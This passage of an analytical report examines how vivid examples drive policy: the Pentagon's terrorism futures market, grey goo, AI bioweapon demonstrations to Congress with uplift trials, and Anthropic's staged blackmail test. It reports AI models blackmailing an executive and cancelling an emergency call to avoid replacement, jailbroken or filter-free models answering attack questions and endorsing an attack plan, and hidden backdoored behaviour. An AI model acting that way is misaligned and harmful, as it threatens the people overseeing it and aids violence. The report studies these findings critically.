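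The surveillance dispute explains why Wyden was looking for something to use against the office, but not why the market collapsed so quickly. Total Information Awareness, with the same director and enemies, survived many months of attacks, whereas the market did not survive its first full day. One reason is that the sample bets offended Republicans who had no quarrel with the surveillance program. Another is that the market was easy to give up, since the Pentagon had spent less than $1 million on it and no senator had constituents who depended on it.

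Public knowledge of the idea did not cause an outcry by itself either. Lewis (2003) notes that *Fortune* had first reported on the program in its March 3 issue, almost five months before the outcry. *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* lists several more stories from that month, including "Project Seeks Terror Clues in Marts" in a trade weekly. At that point, the website with Arafat's name on it did not exist and no senator had taken up the cause, and it seems to have taken both to produce a scandal.

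Hanson's complaint that senators "falsely" accused the team of planning bets on individual attacks is also only partly fair. DARPA itself had used the example of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel when it described FutureMAP to Congress that May. According to the Washington Times, the agency's report described one contract that "pays $1 if an attack takes place" and another that pays $1 if there is no attack. Less than two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, terrorism was the obvious example for an agency seeking money from Congress, but the senators then used it to take the funding away.

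Some of the senators' objections were easy to answer. According to Nextgov, the website would not have accepted more than $100 on any bet. At the sample price of 23 cents, a terrorist could have bought 434 contracts and made a profit of about $334 by carrying out the attack. Looney points out that terrorists can already profit from their attacks in ordinary financial markets. Polk added that a terrorist's bet would move the price, giving the kind of warning the market was meant to provide.

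DARPA's own statement had raised a harder problem, which was whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks. Suppose an informed trader thinks an attack is 80% likely and sees a contract at 23 cents, which looks like a bargain. If a jump in the price would lead the authorities to stop three attacks in four, the attack has only a 20% chance of happening. The contract is then worth 20 cents, so the trader has no reason to buy it. The better the market worked as a warning, the less it would reward informed traders for revealing what they knew. This problem matters much less for a contract on Syria's economic growth.

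Many people thought it wrong to profit from a death. Wyden told Schoen that corn futures were "morally fine" and that trading on atrocities was "morally over the line". Neither a $100 limit nor removing Arafat from the sample screen answers that objection. In a letter to the *Washington Post*, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), Dorgan called it disgusting to promote wagers on assassinations or on "how many U.S. soldiers will die". Traders would in fact have predicted American military casualties, among other totals. Hanson's team could have presented these as a statistic useful to military planners, but a senator could still have read the contract aloud. Hanson did not reject betting on attacks in principle. By 2005 he had written a defence of using futures markets to predict specific features of attacks, and *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005) called this a defence of the "straw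 man" that had sunk the project.

The sample bets probably determined when the market was cancelled and how completely its allies abandoned it. The surveillance dispute would very likely have ended its funding that autumn anyway, and the moral objection would have applied to any version of the market that counted deaths.

### Assassination contracts since 2003

The same objection returned when prediction markets became a large private business. In 2010 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures exchanges, the power to ban contracts on terrorism, assassination or war if they are against the public interest. The Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* describes the recent growth of two platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, and Santa Clara University notes that news organisations now display such markets' odds alongside their polls. In January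 2026 an anonymous Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before American forces captured him. The following month American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi had a contract on whether he would leave office, but its rules barred paying out on a death. It settled the contract at the last price before he died, which angered many traders. Members of Congress responded with bills to ban trading by officials with inside knowledge and contracts on war and death. Daschle had worried that traders would cause the events they bet on, but the worry in 2026 was more often that people who already knew of an attack would profit from it. Unlike the Policy Analysis Market, the platforms were not shut down within a day. They had investors, customers and lawyers, and most of Kalshi's trading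 was on sport.

### Grey goo

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide audience to the idea of assemblers, machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything by putting reactive molecules in the right places. One assembler working alone would be too slow to be useful. Even at a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to put together the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Drexler therefore proposed that assemblers first build copies of themselves.

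Drexler illustrated the result with a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth if they had unlimited materials, though in practice they would run out. In a later chapter, on dangers, he considered machines that could feed on the natural world and spread faster than anyone could stop them. He wrote that people interested in nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem. He raised it to argue that researchers should prepare safeguards before anyone could build such machines.

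Drexler meant the passage as a warning, and for years it remained a curiosity. In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research program. In April the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He quoted Drexler on grey goo, added that it might result from a simple laboratory accident, and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the expression.

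Most scientists funded by the new initiative worked on materials, chemistry and electronics, and had no plans to build an assembler. They saw the image as a threat to the reputation of a field whose name they shared with Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading champion of the initiative, argued that assemblers were impossible. Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them.

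The two debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* on December 1, 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, show that molecular machines can build complex things without fingers. Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his designs used machines that would press reactive molecules together in a controlled position, without fingers or enzymes. Smalley was not persuaded, and ended by telling Drexler that he and people around him had "scared our children".

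That last remark, though it has little to do with chemistry, shows why the image of grey goo was so damaging. The quickest way to reassure the public was to say that nobody could ever build an assembler, which meant dismissing Drexler's whole program.

Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, the technology Drexler proposed, was feasible. The final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists already knew this was possible. The law still required a separate study of responsible development to consider self-replicating machines, the danger Drexler had described.

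In June 2004 Drexler gave up the image of grey goo. "I wish I had never used the term 'grey goo'," he told *Nature*. That month he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which argued that self-copying machines were unnecessary because factories full of fixed molecular machinery could do the same work. Such equipment could not move about or feed on natural materials. They proposed banning anything that resembled a dangerous replicator, and considered new weapons the more serious risk.

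### Did the image cost molecular manufacturing its funding?

In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler argued that the idea of building with individual atoms had made nanotechnology famous and helped win it public money. In his account, researchers in unrelated fields then adopted the name, and their leaders pushed the original idea out because they feared that public alarm about its dangers would threaten their grants.

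Part of this fits the record. Federal spending on nanotechnology roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004, from about $460 million to almost $1 billion a year, while Joy's essay, Crichton's novel and the prince's reported worries were in the news, so grey goo evidently did not frighten Congress away from the field. But the field's leaders had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler, and Smalley's closing remark and the change to the bill are both consistent with their having done so.

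Molecular manufacturing had little funding to lose, which weakens the claim. In 1992, Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore and published a detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*. Yet by the time of Joy's essay, the federal government had paid for only a little theoretical work on the idea, much of it at NASA. Grey goo can't explain why funding was so limited in those years, because few people outside the field had heard of it.

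Scientific doubt explains more. Nobody had built an assembler or any major part of one, while researchers in materials and electronics could promise results within the length of a grant. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council review that Congress had ordered, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, a grant of about $3 million for such work. He was to test whether a microscope's tip could build diamond structures the way Drexler's supporters had proposed.

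Without the grey goo scenario, molecular manufacturing would therefore probably have had more allies and a fair hearing in 2003, when a national study of its feasibility might have led to more money. There is no good evidence that it would also have had a large program. The scenario's effect is hard to test further because people who avoided the field could always give a scientific reason, and often sincerely believed it.

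### How one example replaces a program

The two examples were less incidental than their creators later suggested. Drexler's first design depended on machines that copied themselves, and DARPA had promoted its market as a way to predict attacks. But the examples became so prominent that they misrepresented the programs. A few lines on a sample screen came to represent a hundred or so planned markets, and one imagined accident came to represent a whole way of making things.

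Both examples were also much easier to repeat than to correct. "The Pentagon will take bets on Arafat's assassination" is one short sentence. The accurate reply is that the market would mostly trade on economic and political indicators, that the stakes were tiny, and that the assassination was only a sample, but that officials would still like to know what traders thought about it. That last admission can make the speaker sound worse. Drexler also had to concede that runaway replicators were possible in principle when he explained that no sensible engineer would build them.

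Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Drexler's supporters had years to correct the image and failed, and the people who could have defended the market in 2003 had at least a chance to do so. CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) reports that at the hearing where Warner announced the cancellation, he also told a Democratic colleague that nobody had tried to keep the program secret and that it was modelled on a successful one. Warner apparently knew some of the arguments for the market but decided they were not worth making. Wolfowitz also praised DARPA's imagination when he ended its project.

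These allies gave up little by withdrawing their support. The Pentagon lost a small experiment but kept DARPA, and the nanotechnology initiative kept its budget after losing its association with Drexler. Kalshi and Polymarket could not disown prediction markets without closing, so they fought back, changed some of their rules and kept operating despite examples that involved real deaths and real money. A bad example seems to be most dangerous to a small program inside a large institution, because the institution's leaders can drop the program to protect everything else.

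## Bioweapon demonstrations for officials

Since 2023, researchers and advocates have repeatedly shown American officials that AI models will answer questions about biological weapons. Nobody has had much success in turning this example against the people who use it, the way opponents of the Pentagon's prediction market turned its sample bets against it. Republicans and Democrats both take the bioweapon example seriously, but it has produced little binding law.

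The example supports two main remedies. One is to require AI developers to test their models and block dangerous answers. The other is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The major American suppliers already do this voluntarily, but many others don't.

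### The box at the White House

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to a White House meeting on biological risks. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) adds that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had questioned ChatGPT and packed the box.

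The box was stronger evidence than a transcript because it showed that someone had obtained the parts. But Esvelt is an expert with a laboratory, and he left the parts unassembled, so the officials could not tell from the box whether a novice could have bought the parts or made a working virus from them.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Its main provisions on biology were:

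- Developers had to report to the government on their most powerful models. The reporting threshold, measured in computing power used for training, was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies.
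- The White House science office had to write a framework for DNA screening, and agencies that fund research had to make their grantees buy from suppliers who followed it.

The screening provision attached a condition to federal money, so it did not reach a supplier whose customers had no federal funding.

Officials may well have remembered the box when they drafted the order, but most of the order's ideas were older. The government had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that Esvelt warned Congress about mail-order biology in 2022 and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in 2023 that AI could provide help with bioweapons within two or three years. The box probably helped most by linking an existing remedy to AI, which the White House was about to act on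 anyway.

### Showing Congress

On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building. Visitors could try AI tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented the deployment of drones. The group's statement, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), mentions many congressional staff but names only one member of Congress, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

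CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, preferred private meetings. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reported in January 2026 that CivAI had given about two dozen demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. Its app got well-known AI models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. CivAI co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara said senior staff at one office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this.

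The staff didn't need to know any biology to react that way. They could see that a model had answered a question they had been told it would refuse. However, the app used older models when TIME saw it, and developers had since made their newest models harder to trick. The lobbyists' claim may have been closer to the truth for those models.

The demonstration with the largest audience took place on April 22, 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed briefing by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. Its researchers brought AI models that no longer refuse any request. In *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, Nickel (2026) reported for Politico that the committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer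 in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, described questions about building a nuclear bomb. Members said the session was largely about bombings and mass shootings, so it was only partly a bioweapon demonstration.

NCITE (2026) also published remarks by Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee and was struck by how easy most of the tools were to get. The committee invited the centre back on September 1 to show the models to the whole of Congress. By then, the researchers said, more than 5,000 such models could be downloaded. NCITE (2026) describes three staffers at a laptop that day who had just received a plan for a terrorist attack. One typed, "Should I do this?" and got the answer, "Yes, you should."

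A week after the April briefing, *The New York Times* reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological weapons, which Esvelt and other scientists had shared. Some of the scientists had tested models for AI companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot gave him ideas for an attack that he hadn't thought to ask about, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk.

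Other exercises have senior people act out a technology's consequences instead of showing them the technology. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, ran one for 14 leaders and experts at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. The participants found it plausible, and the organisers later recommended research funding, national AI safety institutes and shared international standards. The exercise could prompt a discussion of remedies, but it couldn't provide evidence that the attack was possible, because the organisers had assumed that when they wrote the scenario.

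### What an official can judge

Pedro Allende, a senior Homeland Security official, explained the September demonstration's appeal as "seeing is believing". He thought typing in an attack plan and watching the answer appear would affect a member of Congress in a way no briefing paper could. Members also chose their own questions, so they had less reason to suspect the presenters of using a script. Garbarino's question was about people like himself, much as the satellite stories in the As-If Machine experiments were about the participant's own life.

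Officials usually can't judge whether the AI's answer would work, which is a particular weakness of bioweapon demonstrations. TIME's reporter admitted the same difficulty with CivAI's app. CivAI used to show state officials AI-made fakes of their own voices and faces, and Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* quotes a California legislator who called the copies of him "strikingly accurate". Almost nobody in Congress could judge instructions for making a virus as well as he could judge a copy of himself.

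In a useful comparison at NCITE's briefing, the researchers gave the same request for an attack plan to an ordinary model, which refused, and to an altered one, which complied. This shows what the safeguards do, but to show uplift, the researchers would have had to compare the altered model with a search engine or a library. The "Yes, you should" was probably the most disturbing moment of the September event, but it didn't make any attack easier to carry out.

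Experts can partly check the answers for officials. Hiregowdara said independent biologists had found the instructions in CivAI's app "by and large correct". *The New York Times* showed its transcripts to seven specialists, some of whom were alarmed. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought some chats could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. Both worried more about people with experience than about amateurs.

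The presenters keep the details secret to avoid helping an attacker. That is responsible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claims. Google told TIME that it could not verify CivAI's research without seeing it.

AI companies object more generally that producing convincing text doesn't make someone able to build a weapon. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told *The New York Times* that there was "an enormous difference" between producing "plausible-sounding text" and giving people what they would need to act. OpenAI said that one of the transcripts would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, and Google said its model's answers contained only public information.

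The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic does not deny the danger. Sanderford said the company deliberately blocks some harmless biology questions to be safe, and Amodei has called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". The disagreement is about how much a given answer would help, which researchers can measure.

### What the uplift trials found

Early trials found little evidence that chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which 100 people planned how to make a biological threat, some using GPT-4 and the internet and others using only the internet. GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, attack plans were about equally viable whether or not the planners had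 a chatbot. Both results date from early 2024 and concern models that are now long out of date.

Two studies published in February 2026 tested much better models, from 2025, and seem at first to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with a comparison. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

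The study was small, with 57 novices, and only ten of them did all the written tests. The researchers also couldn't hide from participants whether they had AI. But the effect is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that a more skilful user would have got better results with them.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without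 the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% versus 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

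The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with those models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the comparison had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

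As the weeks passed, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Officials watching a demonstration are more like the participants without AI, because they see fluent answers and never have to use them.

The two studies used models of about the same generation, so most of the gap between their results probably comes from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. A common explanation is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If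 bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift.

Several of the same researchers, all at RAND or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had already disputed the view that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop attackers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so the inexperience of would-be attackers is weak protection.

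Experienced people may gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with a written exercise for 33 biologists with doctorates. Their plans for a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though no plan was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, the people Kuhn and Palacios worry about most.

Laboratory evidence will probably always lag behind the models. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, a co-author reported for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. Developers released four new frontier models while participants were still at work. The result still led several experts to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters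 thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

Developers can run quicker tests, but these leave a lot out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper. The result was not statistically significant. The trial compared Reflection's model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with the internet. This is a fair way to estimate what one more release adds to the danger, but if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each can truthfully report little uplift while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

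The demonstrations suggest more than the evidence supports. AI now gives novices a great deal of help with the parts of biology done at a desk. In the laboratory, the models of 2025 gave novices modest help at best, and the effect of current models is unknown. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) reports CivAI's view that AI had raised the number of people able to recreate a virus such as polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000, and that the number could reach 1.5 million in 2028. No trial has shown an increase on that scale.

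### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House's 2024 screening framework was a separate document, and that spring Trump told officials to revise it by August. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the framework's main idea, that institutions with federal funding should buy DNA only from suppliers who screen. It also called for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

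No new policy came out in August 2025 or in the twelve months that followed. A Washington Post report from August 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, offers one reason. Biden's White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of his term, but former officials said that under Trump there were times when nobody there worked on it full-time. A White House official replied that the Biden policy had been inadequate despite the larger staff, and that the administration was strengthening it.

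In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI wrote a letter asking Congress for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, notes that the letter was organised in part by the Foundation for American Innovation, whose Dean Ball defended the proposal in the *Wall Street Journal* as a reasonable thing for society to insist on. OpenAI announced a biodefence program on the same day, so the letter was also good publicity.

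The same week, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their most powerful models for government review before release. The review is voluntary and covers cybersecurity but not biology. Advocates had spent three years showing officials what AI might do with a virus, but the administration had changed its mind about oversight that spring, after new models proved able to hack into computer networks.

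The replacement screening policy, which covers only federally funded science, finally appeared in the autumn. Newsroom America listed a report on it on November 23. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable and urges Congress to extend it to all other buyers, adding that the text of such a law already exists. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a screening bill early in 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

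No comparable rule covers the chatbots themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. The company blocked them, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required it to.

### Why agreement produced little binding law

Screening addresses a new problem and imposes a modest duty, two features that kept earlier state AI laws bipartisan. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes its momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wants screening required by law. Suppliers who already screen have a commercial reason to want this, since a law would impose the same cost on competitors who don't. Presenting screening as a security measure also suits Republicans, and messages about weapons of mass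 destruction did best with Trump voters in Seismic's survey.

The law that AI company leaders asked for in June would ask little of their own companies. It would regulate companies that sell DNA, without requiring AI developers to test a model, delay a release or accept liability. Screening DNA orders would still protect people even if AI turned out to give attackers little help. But agreement on screening is poor evidence that the demonstrations have built support for rules on AI, even though some AI laws now name biological weapons in their definitions of catastrophe.

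The demonstrations also don't point to a particular remedy, so members could be alarmed by them and still disagree on what to vote for. CivAI says it doesn't pitch specific policies. The models at the April briefing were free to download and run on a private computer, so neither a duty on Anthropic or OpenAI nor a DNA-screening law would have stopped them from answering Garbarino's question about kidnapping.

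Executive action was the fastest way to turn the example into policy because it did not require Congress, and both Biden and Trump used it. It was also easy to undo. After Trump revoked Biden's order, developers no longer had to report on their models, and the screening rules remained unsettled for more than a year. A statute would have been harder to remove, but Hopkins lists congressional gridlock and limits on legal jurisdiction among the obstacles to one.

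Nobody has yet carried out a mass attack with AI's help. Most experts who spoke to *The New York Times* thought a major biological catastrophe was unlikely, though it could be enormous. Lucas Hansen, CivAI's other founder, told Gross that most Americans were unaware of the issue, and agreed that governments might not take it seriously until AI had contributed to a real attack. A committee chair who postpones a screening bill therefore upsets few voters and can still support it in principle.

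## Staged and imagined rogue AI: the blackmail test and AI 2027

A bioweapon demonstration shows a model answering a question that a real attacker might ask. Advocates who warn about loss of control had a harder task, because until 2026 they could point to few real cases. They relied on staged tests, in which researchers gave a model a reason and an opportunity to act against the people it worked for, and on narrative forecasts of how developers might lose control within a few years. Both reached senior politicians, but opponents could object that the scenarios were invented.

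### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long safety report called a system card. One passage described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

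Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published the following month, describes a larger version of the test with 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that managed a company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the instructions gave Alex the primary goal of serving American interests and did not tell it to blackmail anyone. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Johnson was having an affair.

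The researchers deliberately removed alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any likely successor held the same views. Steering any misbehaviour towards blackmail made the models easier to compare. The table shows how often six of them attempted blackmail in 100 runs.

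| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 16 models, the average blackmail rate was about 62% with both pressures, 33% with the threat alone and zero with neither. Telling Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96% to 37%. In another scenario, which Anthropic calls "extremely contrived", Johnson is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. Nine of the ten models in the published results cancelled it at least some of the time.

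### From the report to the headlines

The system card stated plainly that in the May test, the model's "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement", a passage that Quartz quoted. When the model had more options, it tended to take milder steps, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included both points, but only halfway through the article. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* explained the two options beneath a headline that put the reader in the engineer's place. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* began by saying that an AI model could blackmail developers "and isn't afraid to use it". A headline can include the forced choice, as *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* does, but such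 a headline is longer and less alarming.

In June, news coverage began to include blackmail rates. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave *Fortune*'s readers the highest figure in the study. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reported rates between 65% and 96%, a range that covers 11 of the 16 models and leaves out the five that blackmailed least. Anthropic's report contributed to this emphasis. Its first chart shows five popular models, all at 79% or above, while GPT-4o's 15% appears much further down.

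Research on health news suggests that such choices at the source matter a great deal. In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 British university press releases with the studies behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release overstated what a study showed about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release was accurate. The comparison can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that researchers should reread their own summaries before blaming journalists. Unlike most of the exaggerated press releases in Sumner's study, Anthropic's summary stated the main condition clearly, but many headlines still omitted it.

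Readers may also forget a condition they have read. Communication researchers use the term exemplification for the way individual cases in a news story shape readers' impressions, often more than the statistics beside them. In a 1994 experiment, Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people a magazine article about carjacking. The article described how carjackings usually turn out, but in some versions the victims in the examples died. Readers of those versions overestimated how often carjackings were fatal. Other studies have found that examples affect people's sense of how common something is more than their own opinions about it.

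The blackmail test was unusual because its statistic reinforced the misleading impression. The 96% figure is the frequency of blackmail in one situation, which the researchers had adjusted until blackmail became likely, but readers will naturally take it for the frequency of blackmail by AI systems in general. The rate in ordinary use would correct that impression, and Anthropic knew of no cases there.

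Later retellings continued to leave out the conditions of the test. In February 2026, a video clip spread online of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the tests at a conference the year before. According to NDTV, McGregor said yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill a person. A widely shared post described Claude as "willing to blackmail and kill". That May, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. In *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, Siddell (2026) reported this for GB News as a case of too much science fiction.

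In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans three articles on AI's dangers, apparently including Anthropic's report on the blackmail test. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the results on fear of losing control were inconclusive. There was no comparison group for these articles, and the effect of Anthropic's report can't be separated from that of the other articles. Still, the fall in confidence is awkward for Anthropic, whose report had called for more safety testing.

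### In the hearing room

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to provide "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026) reproduced the remark on a widely read technology blog.

The test came up in Congress within weeks. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a June 25 hearing on competition with China. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, told Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, that Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer with damaging information it had not verified. Dunn stressed that this was an experiment but did not mention that the researchers had closed off the alternatives. He was worried that "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data, and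 he asked whether he should be.

Clark did not mention the closed-off alternatives either. He said Dunn shouldn't worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Although the test was of an American model, he suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for months and then another. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that someone could build such behaviour into a model and that it was very hard to detect. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

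The committee's top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a planned AGI Safety Act, which would require highly capable AI to be aligned with human values. An account quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The transcript is good evidence that the blackmail test got attention, but it can't show that the test changed anyone's position. Krishnamoorthi's bill was already in preparation.

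Outside Congress, commentators and advocates also adopted the example. A Lawfare analysis treated it as support for long-standing warnings about rogue AI. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* lets visitors press a button and watch an email agent learn that it will be replaced. The OECD was more careful, and the entry in its AI incident database, *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), classifies the reported behaviour as a hazard, meaning plausible future harm, rather than an incident.

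### Is a contrived test evidence?

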